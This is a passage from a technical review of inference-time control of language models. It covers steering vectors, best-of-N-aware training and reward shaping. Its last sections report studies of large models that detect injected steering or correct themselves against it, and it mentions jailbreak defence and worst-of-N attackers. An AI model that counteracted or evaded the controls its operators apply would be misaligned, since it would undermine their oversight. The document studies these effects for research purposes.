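Here $\mu$ is the average length of that model's activations. If training doubles that length, the added vector also becomes twice as long, so $c$ keeps roughly the same meaning.

Some vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity to the corresponding vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Later vectors generally worked better. Post-training weakened the effect, mostly at the DPO stage. Early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the chat version of a second model, Apertus-8B, so transfer depends on the behaviour as well as the model.

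*AntiPaSTO* (2026), a paper on steering for honesty, also reports a drop at DPO. In the chat branch of OLMo-3-7B, its steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 after reinforcement learning. In the reasoning branch, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, so more training does not always make a model harder to steer.

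A vector may also transfer only part of its benefit. Sinii and colleagues used a reward to train vectors on the chat or maths versions of three models, then moved them to the pretrained versions. The vectors gave 28% to 74% of the improvement from vectors trained on the pretrained models. Moving vectors from the pretrained models to the chat or maths versions, as an operator would after fine-tuning, also helped in most cases. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), a persona vector from a Llama 2 chat model worked on a version fine-tuned with LoRA on Chinese instructions, even when the prompts were in Chinese.

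### What to check after each training run

These results suggest a routine for anyone who fine-tunes a controlled model:

1. Measure the behaviour on held-out prompts with control on and off, before and after training. The difference between on and off shows what control still contributes. For embedded steering, the "off" version is an unsteered copy that has had the same training.
2. Test whatever the controller reads. For a probe, this means labelled examples run through the new model. For a value function, it means having the new model finish some partial responses several times and comparing its success rate with the predictions, including which candidate token comes out ahead.
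3. Repeat the search for a good strength in the setting where the model will work. An agent needs its own tests, at several strengths, with a check that its text is still coherent.
4. Test for side effects again, even if the intended behaviour has survived. A stronger response to the same vector can also do more damage.
5. If the controller fails, try the cheapest repair first. Rescaling a vector or realigning activations may be enough, and refitting is the next step. Then test the repaired controller on prompts that played no part in the repair.

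An operator with many controllers can test the riskiest first. Duan trained a predictor to identify which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. When only 30% of the cases could be checked, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing them with a table of past averages. After a model is compressed without fine-tuning, its probes usually need only a spot check, but Glass and colleagues did not test whether embedded steering survives compression.

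## Training a model for the control it will run under

Developers usually fine-tune a model to do well by itself and add inference-time control afterwards. If they know which control the model will run under, they can train it for that control instead. The model that performs best under that control may not perform best without it.

Suppose three models attempt the same problems, and a perfect checker returns a correct answer whenever at least one attempt is correct.

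| Model | Chance of solving each problem | One attempt | Four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on every problem | 50% | 94% |
| B | 100% on half the problems, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% |
| C | 100% on 60% of the problems, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

Model A fails four times in a row on 6% of problems ($0.5^4$). More attempts do not help B or C because they give the same result every time. Choosing a model by single-attempt accuracy would therefore favor C, which scores 34 points below A under best-of-4.

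Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With four attempts, the slope is 2.9 at $p$ = 10% and 0.004 at $p$ = 90%. Training for pass@4 therefore weights a small gain in $p$ on the harder problem 729 times as heavily as the same gain on the easier one, whereas training for a single attempt weights them equally.

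### Does ordinary training remove variety?

Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to make models more like C. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes experiments by Yue and colleagues in which the RL-trained model fell behind its base model once both had enough attempts. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiments, a decoder that took most of its tokens from the base model solved more problems in 256 attempts than the RL model did.

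*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover for Qwen3-14B. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop could come from a single problem.

Measuring response variety directly gives clearer evidence. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), training a Qwen2.5 model using RL with GRPO lowered three measures of variety on all six maths tests. One measure fell by 35% on grade-school word problems but only 8% on olympiad problems.

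SFT can also reduce best-of-N accuracy and pass@N. Both fell well below the original model's when Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on expert maths solutions. They suspect overfitting, so lost variety may not be the only cause. DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF, which concentrates probability on high-reward responses, so DPO should also make outputs less varied. These experiments used only SFT and RL, so they do not show by how much.

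### Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train a model to maximise the reward of the response that best-of-N returns:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{BoN}}}[R(x,y)]$$

The difficulty is that best-of-N picks the top-scoring response, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that pick unchanged, so the choice itself provides no gradient. The probability of each pick does change smoothly, though. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the formula for the case where no two responses tie:

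$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) = N\,\pi(y \mid x)\,F(y)^{N-1}$$

Here $F(y)$ is the share of the model's responses that score below $y$. With $N = 4$, best-of-N makes a top-scoring response four times as likely and a median one half as likely. Chow and colleagues use an approximation that is easier to train with, $\pi_{\text{BoN}} \propto \pi\, e^{\lambda_N F}$, where $\lambda_N$ grows with $N$.

Since $F$ also depends on the model, the gradient has two parts. If the response that best-of-N picks gets an above-average reward, training raises its probability and lowers the probability of responses that the checker would have scored higher. This can teach the model to avoid answers that the checker overrates.

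When answers are simply right or wrong and the checker is perfect, one version of the method learns only from correct responses and weights each by

$$w(p) = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

With $N = 4$, the weight is 0.85 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time.

On the MATH test with a learned checker, this kind of training raised Gemma 2B's best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. A version trained with the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. On programming problems, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary RL lowered it to 59.8%.

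The gap between 30.8% and 67.0% shows how often a weak checker can pass over a correct answer that the model produced. Training with the checker used at test time worked best for best-of-32 but barely improved pass@N, so a developer has to train for the checker that will be used.

Training for 32 attempts also raised single-attempt accuracy from 22% to 26%, so training for many attempts does not necessarily make a model less accurate when it gets only one.

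Best-of-N distillation trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N would have returned. Dai and Du point out that distillation does the search during training, while best-of-N-aware training keeps the search at inference and makes better use of it.

### InfAlign: changing the reward

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, also December 2024) proves that, for any way of selecting or processing responses at inference time, ordinary RLHF can find the best model for that procedure if the reward is suitably transformed. The right transformation is generally hard to compute, but the paper offers a practical method for best-of-N and similar procedures.

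The program first calibrates the reward. For each prompt, it samples 100 responses from the reference model, then replaces a new response's reward with the share of those samples that the new response beats, counting ties as half. A calibrated reward of 0.9 therefore means the same on every prompt, even if the original reward model scores responses to some prompts higher than others.

The program then transforms this share $u$. For best-of-4, $e^{10u}$ worked well. It puts 63% of the reward's full range in the top tenth of responses, so training concentrates on producing excellent answers. Worst-of-N represents an attacker who asks the same question repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer. For worst-of-4, $-e^{-10u}$ worked well because training concentrates on eliminating terrible answers when 63% of the range is in the bottom tenth.

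In theory, the best transformation for these procedures does not depend on the language model or the reward model, so Balashankar and colleagues could search for it in quick simulations before training a real model. On PaLM 2 S, their method raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best earlier method. Worst-of-4 win rates for harmlessness rose by up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

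The two transformations also show that "training for inference" can mean different things. A chatbot might run under best-of-N for ordinary users while attackers run worst-of-N on it, and each case needs a different reward.

### Reward design as a leader-follower game

A designer can also change the reward to suit a model that stays frozen. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer moves first by choosing a reward $r$. The response is the usual reweighted distribution, $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the designer can predict it and choose the reward accordingly.

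In the paper's example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using these values as rewards with $\beta = 1$ raises the neutral response's probability to only 23%, for an average user value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, for an average user value of 1.69.

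With only two answers, this is the same as using the original rewards and cutting $\beta$ to a third. With more answers, the best reward has a different shape. It gives the maximum, $B$, to every answer the user values above a threshold $m$ and zero to every answer below it. The threshold has to equal the average value that the controlled model then delivers:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_m}[r_{\text{user}}(x,y)]$$

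Here $\pi_m$ is the distribution under the threshold reward. In the example, $m$ is 1.69, which lies between the two answers. In practice, the paper estimates $m$ from ten sampled responses per prompt and replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, because a tiny change in score could otherwise flip the reward from zero to $B$.

Shaping the reward this way raised the average reward of ARGS by 0.10 to 0.32 points in four settings and that of Controlled Decoding by 0.14 and 0.27 in two. The paper left out shaped Controlled Decoding in the other two settings, where the ordinary version had not improved on the base model. The unshaped methods already ran at their best strength, so the gains do not come simply from a smaller $\beta$. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses better than or equal to the unshaped ones in 66.83% of comparisons on average. The paper leaves using the shaped reward to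 train a model's weights for future work.

### Training for many attempts in 2025 and 2026

Later work made training for best-of-N simpler and extended it to other procedures. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), for example, covers training on responses that the current model did not generate. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) derive a weight for each procedure and multiply the ordinary gradient by it, which adds almost no computation. For pass@N with SFT, their weight is the $w(p)$ given above.

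They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on maths problems and measured pass@k.

| Training | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| SFT for 4 attempts | 15.2 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| SFT for 16 attempts | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| SFT for 64 attempts | 13.5 | 28.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

Each model did best at the number of attempts it was trained for. The standard errors are between 1.5 and 2.2 points, so the gain at 64 attempts is more certain than the loss at one.

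Majority voting needs a different weight, one that is largest where the vote is close, because making the correct answer more common has no effect once it wins the vote. SFT with this weight raised accuracy with 16 votes from 23.6% to 25.9%, a gain within the margin of error. The same idea with RL raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0% and accuracy with 16 votes from 19.2% to 23.0%.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain the loss at one attempt as a conflict between problems. Raising $p$ on any single problem improves both pass@1 and pass@k, but all the problems share the same weights, so an update that helps one can hurt another. Suppose an update raises success on a hard problem from 10% to 11% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. Average pass@1 falls by half a point, but average pass@4 rises by 1.4 points, so training for pass@4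 would favor this update. The loss occurs only if improving the hard problems hurts the others enough, which may be why Chow and colleagues saw a gain at one attempt instead.

Training for best-of-N can also be expensive if every prompt needs N responses. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, estimate the expected best reward from a much smaller sample:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] \approx \mu + c\,\sigma$$

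Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the upper tail, for example the top quarter, and $c$ grows with $N$. For best-of-32 and the top quarter, $c$ is about 1.6. A tail with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 gives an expected best reward of 6.6, while one with mean 5.5 and standard deviation 0.4 gives 6.1. The estimate assumes the tail follows a normal distribution. It also depends on the reward model's highest scores, where over-optimisation does the most harm.

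### One adapter per attempt

Even a model that varies its approach wastes some attempts on approaches it has already tried. If it uses five approaches equally often, five attempts cover all five only 3.84% of the time. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore trains five LoRA adapters on one frozen model and takes one response from each.

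The adapters train together by reinforcement learning. After each set of five responses, the program picks one correct response at random and reinforces only the adapter that wrote it. The reinforcement is 1 minus the share of correct responses, so it is 0.8 when only one response is correct and zero when all five are. An adapter therefore gets the most reinforcement for solving problems that the others cannot.

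On Sudoku puzzles, training five adapters together for pass@5 gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a pass@5 of 80.3%, compared with 74.2% for a single adapter trained for the same objective. A single adapter five times as large also scored 74.2%, so the gain did not come from having more weights to train. For 44.0% of the examples, exactly one of the five adapters found the solution, and for only 6.0% did all five find it. Five adapters trained separately also did worse than the five trained together.

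The method improved pass@5 on all four reasoning tasks tested but lowered pass@1 on most of them. It suits a service that always makes five attempts and can check them, because a user who saw only one adapter's answer would often be worse off.

### Steering during training

Developers can also apply activation steering during training, to keep an unwanted trait out of the weights or to prepare the model for later steering.

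Anthropic's 2025 paper on persona vectors introduced preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. As a simplified example, suppose the training data would push the model's activations from 0 to 3 along the direction for sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce this shift. If steering adds 3 during training, the activations are already where the data would push them, so training doesn't change the weights in that direction. Removing the vector then returns the activations to 0. If steering adds 5, training changes the weights to produce a shift of −2, and the final model is less sycophantic than the original.

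The paper fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chat models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Preventative steering limited these traits and preserved general knowledge better than subtracting the vector after training. But a constant vector can replace only the part of the change that is the same in every context, so the model may still learn a form of the trait that appears only in certain conversations.

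KL-then-steer, from the 2024 paper *Steering Without Side Effects*, prepares a model to run with steering. It adds the steering vector while the model runs on harmless prompts, and trains the weights to keep the steered model's token probabilities close to the original model's. The developer then uses the vector on prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious. If the classifier flags a harmless prompt by mistake, steering should do little damage to the answer.

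The training could also teach the model to ignore the vector on every prompt, so the method has to be tested on harmful prompts too. The best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks compared with the original Llama-2-7B chat model, and was almost as helpful on harmless requests. The same approach made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers suggested by users. Both results are from fairly small models. Measuring the broader set of side effects in SteerScope would be a harder test of whether the training protects abilities in general.

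### Training the model, the controller or both

The three models at the start of this section also show why training the model and the control one at a time can miss a better combination. Suppose a developer uses model C with one attempt and gets 60% accuracy. Switching to four attempts leaves accuracy at 60%, and switching to model A instead lowers it to 50%. Neither change helps by itself, but making both raises accuracy to 94%.

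Researchers have many times tested fitting the controller to the model and fitting the model to the controller. Learned decoding adapters and shaped rewards fit the controller to a frozen model, which leaves the model unchanged for other uses. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, InfAlign and KL-then-steer fit the model to a fixed controller. This can change what the model is able to produce, but a developer who later changes the checker or the number of attempts may have to retrain the model.

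Chow and colleagues found signs that training a model and its controller together could help. Their model did well on easy problems at low temperatures with few attempts, but needed higher temperatures and more attempts on harder ones. They kept the temperature and the number of attempts fixed during training. A controller that chose these settings for each problem could be trained alongside the model, but each would have to keep adapting to changes in the other.

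In the closest experiment so far, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model and a temperature policy jointly. They trained every policy they compared this way, so the scores show which policy worked better but not whether joint training was worthwhile. Testing that would require comparing joint training with training only the model, training only the controller, and training the two one after the other, all with the same total compute.

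## How control changes with model size

Most steering experiments so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger ones. Other kinds of control show no simple pattern with size. A 7B guide matched DPO less closely when guiding a 70B model than a 13B one, and the AutoTTS program clearly beat adaptive voting only on the two smallest of four models. HyperSteer and FLAS have no results above 9B. Researchers have tested the effect of size most directly with steering vectors, and their results seem to conflict.

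### Three results that seem to conflict

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 chat towards or away from refusing dangerous requests. They added a difference-of-means vector at one layer, trying every layer in turn. Each test question offered a refusal and a compliant answer, and they measured how much steering changed the model's choice. The largest change became smaller as the models grew, and they fitted the curve

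$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\, e^{-0.42x}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. It also has three adjustable constants for only three models, so a good fit says little about other sizes.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) instead reports a rise with model size. The experiment used five pretrained Pythia models and 23 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia".

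| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The first row measures steerability indirectly. Billa applied the unembedding matrix to the activations at each layer and counted a concept as steerable if the top-scoring token was the correct answer for more than 10% of prompts at some layer. This measure correlates strongly with successful steering at 6.9B (0.86) but less so at 160M (0.42), and it also tends to rise when a model knows more of the answers. The second row shows the actual effect of steering, which more than tripled between 160M and 410M but did not clearly grow after that.

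In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-32B towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text, using four kinds of vector at ten strengths each. They wanted the steered text for training safety classifiers, so they used a stricter standard of success, the harmonic mean of how strongly the text showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and how varied its wording was. The 7B model scored higher in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and vector, significantly so in 8, and the 32B model scored significantly higher in the other 2. Because the researchers tested only two models, they limit this conclusion to OLMo.

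All three results could be correct, because the experiments measured different things: a choice between two given answers, the probability of one word, and the quality of whole responses. But none of the experiments adjusted the steering strength to the length of each model's activations.

### The same strength can be a different dose

Adding a steering vector of length 10 changes a model's activations by 25% if they have length 40, but by only 12.5% if they have length 80. If the model with longer activations is also the larger one, an experimenter who uses the same strength for both could wrongly conclude that larger models are harder to steer.

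Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how a mismatch of this kind can contribute to a false scaling law. They steered five Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris, using unscaled vectors at a fixed layer and strength, and measured the probability of the first target token. The effect grew steadily from the 0.6B model to the 14B model, but the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, with no steady relation to model size.

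They then set the strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

With $c = 0.25$, the change is 25% in every model. They also used some concepts to choose the layer and strength, then tested those settings on other concepts. To pass, the Paris vector had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo vector had to do the opposite, and random vectors had to do neither.

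| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that passed, fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Concepts that passed, layer and strength chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Average effect with the chosen layer and strength | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

Steering worked at every model size after this calibration. The average effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), which is not a significant trend, but Wu and colleagues point out that a moderate rise is still possible.

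The uncertainty is probably larger than that interval, which comes from resampling concepts and so leaves out variation between models. The effect fell from 17.2 at 1.7B to 6.9 at 4B, then rose to 13.2 at 8B. An ordinary regression on the five averages gives a standard error of about 1.3 per doubling of model size, four times the slope.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that correcting any one of the three problems (the units, the measure or the choice of layer and strength) removes the apparent scaling law. When they corrected only the measure, the slope was 0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, which barely includes zero. Their results are good evidence that the original trend was unreliable, but they do not show that size has no effect.

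### How to measure the dose

Activation lengths can differ even more between model families. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measured strength relative to the typical difference between a model's activations for different clinical categories. This difference had a length of 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B, although the Gemma model is smaller. A strength that steered Qwen was only 2% of this difference in Gemma, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector. A properly scaled strength changed 118. The paper recommends reporting the number of changed answers with every result, so that readers can tell whether the strength was too low or the model is hard to steer.

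*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead measures strength relative to the length of each token's activation, and tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The two measures can lead to different comparisons between models. Suppose two models have activations of length 80, but the natural difference between concepts is 8 in one and 20 in the other. A vector of length 10 is 12.5% of the activation length in both models, but 125% of the natural difference in the first and 50% in the second.

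Testing a wide range of strengths makes the choice of unit less important. If a small model works best at strength 0.5 and a large one at 1, testing both at only one of these strengths favours the model that works best there. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that as strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. The strength at which it peaks depends on the prompt. They found similar patterns in eleven language models.

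### Other differences between the studies

| Study | Models | Layer | Strength | Side effects compared across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Chat | Best single layer | One | None |
| Billa | Pretrained | Best single layer | One | None |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo-2 | Every layer | Ten, the same for both models | Coherence and variety |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 series | Pretrained | Single layer chosen on other concepts | Several fractions of the activation | None |

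The best layer for steering varied between studies, from about 40% of the way through the network for refusal in Llama 2 to about 80% for concepts in Qwen3. On Gemma-2-2B, Billa found that steering towards one-word answers worked in late layers but had almost no effect in the middle layer. In a study that fixes the layer, a poor choice of layer could therefore look like an effect of model size.

Steering every layer, as in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), avoids the need to choose one. But this adds more vectors in a model with more layers, so the total amount of steering may grow with model size. In one test on OLMo-2-7B, Deshpande and colleagues needed strengths of 7 to 19 at a single layer to get results similar to steering every layer at strengths of 0.4 to 1.

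The amount of data used to fit the vector also matters. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the number of examples used to fit a vector for a vegan persona on an 8B model. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as strength increased. Wu and colleagues built each concept's vector from only about three to eight sentences. Braun and colleagues found that vectors based on so few examples vary widely, so noise in Wu and colleagues' vectors could hide a trend with model size.

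Training can also change how steerable a model is at a fixed size. In *AntiPaSTO*, for example, steerability dropped after DPO. Steering the Llama 2 chat models away from refusal worked better than steering them towards it, and Ali and colleagues suspect this is because the models had already learned to refuse. If the larger models refused more often than the smaller ones before steering, there was less room to increase their refusal rate.

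Most of these comparisons also leave out side effects, which could change the ranking of the models. A model that seems easy to steer may simply be losing more relevance in its answers. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering reduced the average relevance of answers to 44 out of 100, compared with about 79 or more for prompting.

### Steering models of 70 billion parameters

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* showed steady steering at 70B parameters. Wu and colleagues also found clear effects in all five of their models between 24B and 72B. Their published scores allow a rough comparison within four model families.

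| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11.0 | 70B | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 13.1 | 32B | 4.9 |
| Mistral | 8B | 7.0 | 24B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 21.0 | 27B | 22.9 |

The effect is smaller in the larger model in three of the four families. However, the search on the larger models covered only two layers and three strengths, so it may have missed their best settings, and Wu and colleagues do not infer a trend from these scores. Compression is probably not the main cause of the smaller effect, since Qwen3-32B scored 4.9 and 4.3 at two levels of precision.

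*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) steered a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B and raised its accuracy on three tests by 0.6 to 1.8 points. On one of these tests the model already scored 98.6% without steering, so even perfect steering could have added only 1.4 points there.

### Whether larger models detect steering

In a typical detection experiment, researchers tell the model in the prompt that they may have injected a "thought" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

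*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. Depending on the layer, Llama 3.1 405B reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of coherent responses, and Qwen3-235B in 3.6% to 53.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 50 of these for Llama and 30 for Qwen. The models often named the wrong concept, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

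Steering also made Qwen more likely to give other false answers. At one of the settings where detection worked best, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection was more frequent than either error, so a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell steering from an unusual prompt. In some trials they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as steering too. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual.

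Whether a model detects steering depends on more than its size. Qwen3-32B reported injections, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B almost never did. The prompt also has a large effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B's detection accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the prompt included a document favourable to introspection, because its false-alarm rate rose to 97%.

Training can also improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which LoRA fine-tuning produced up to 95.5% accuracy, with no false alarms. *Steering Awareness* (2025) notes that test designers can remove clues from a prompt more easily than they can hide a change in the activations from the model's own computation.

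A model that detects steering may still follow it. Lederman and Mahowald think the models named the right concept mainly because steering made them likely to talk about it.

### Whether larger models correct for steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for models that recover from steering partway through a response. They asked five models to explain everyday tasks and school subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer.

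The 70B model restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from 2B to 27B parameters, each improved their answers in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart.

This difference may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues steered the smaller models between 48% and 62% of the way through their layers, but steered the 70B model at 41% because that gave better results. Steering earlier leaves more layers that could counteract the vector. The models were also trained differently, and McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of training from that of size.

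Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model does not need to detect the vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model the off-topic openings, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Continued steering therefore makes recovery harder.

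Something beyond the on-topic text already written may help the model stay on topic after a restart. Under continued steering, text after a successful restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text after an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length. But this comparison included only responses that had improved after a restart, so selection could explain part of the difference. Turning off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while turning off random features did not.

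Explicit recovery is too rare to seriously hinder steering at present, although the experiment did not count recoveries without an explicit restart. Instructing the 70B model to stop and return to the topic raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its recovery rate to 14.8%, so an operator who combines steering with such an instruction could accidentally weaken the steering. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards safety-related behaviour.

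### Separating size from training

A better experiment would use at least four model sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers would tune every size on the same data and save each model after pretraining, after SFT and after preference optimisation. They would also need at least two training runs per size, since the Qwen3 results suggest that differences between individual models can be larger than any trend with size.

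For every saved model, they would fit new vectors from the same examples and choose the layer on held-out behaviours. They would then test strengths from almost no effect to incoherent text, recording the wanted behaviour, the number of changed answers and the side effects. This gives a full trade-off curve for each model. The effect $E$ could then be compared at an equal cost, such as a two-point loss in relevance:

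$$E = a + b \log_2 N + c_s + d_s \log_2 N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $s$ is the training stage, with $c_s$ and $d_s$ set to zero for pretrained models. The slope $b$ is the effect of doubling the size of a pretrained model, and $d_s$ is the change in that slope due to later training.

Suppose steering changes behaviour by 20 points in a pretrained 1B model and 18 in a pretrained 8B model, but by 15 and 6 points after preference optimisation. Each doubling of model size then reduces the effect by an average of about 0.7 points before tuning and 3 points after it. Researchers who tested only the tuned models would attribute the decline to size, although it depends mostly on how tuning affects larger models. The comparison should be repeated at several levels of side effects, because the model that responds most to steering may differ between levels.

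Researchers could test whether larger models resist steering by steering every model at the same relative depth and, separately, giving each model off-topic text without steering. If larger models returned to the topic more often in both cases, they would probably just be better at correcting their own text. If their advantage were larger under steering, that would be stronger evidence that they counteract the steering vector itself.

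A first version of this experiment could use Pythia's pretrained models, because all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. The largest has 12 billion parameters, so testing whether the results hold at 70 billion would require new training runs.
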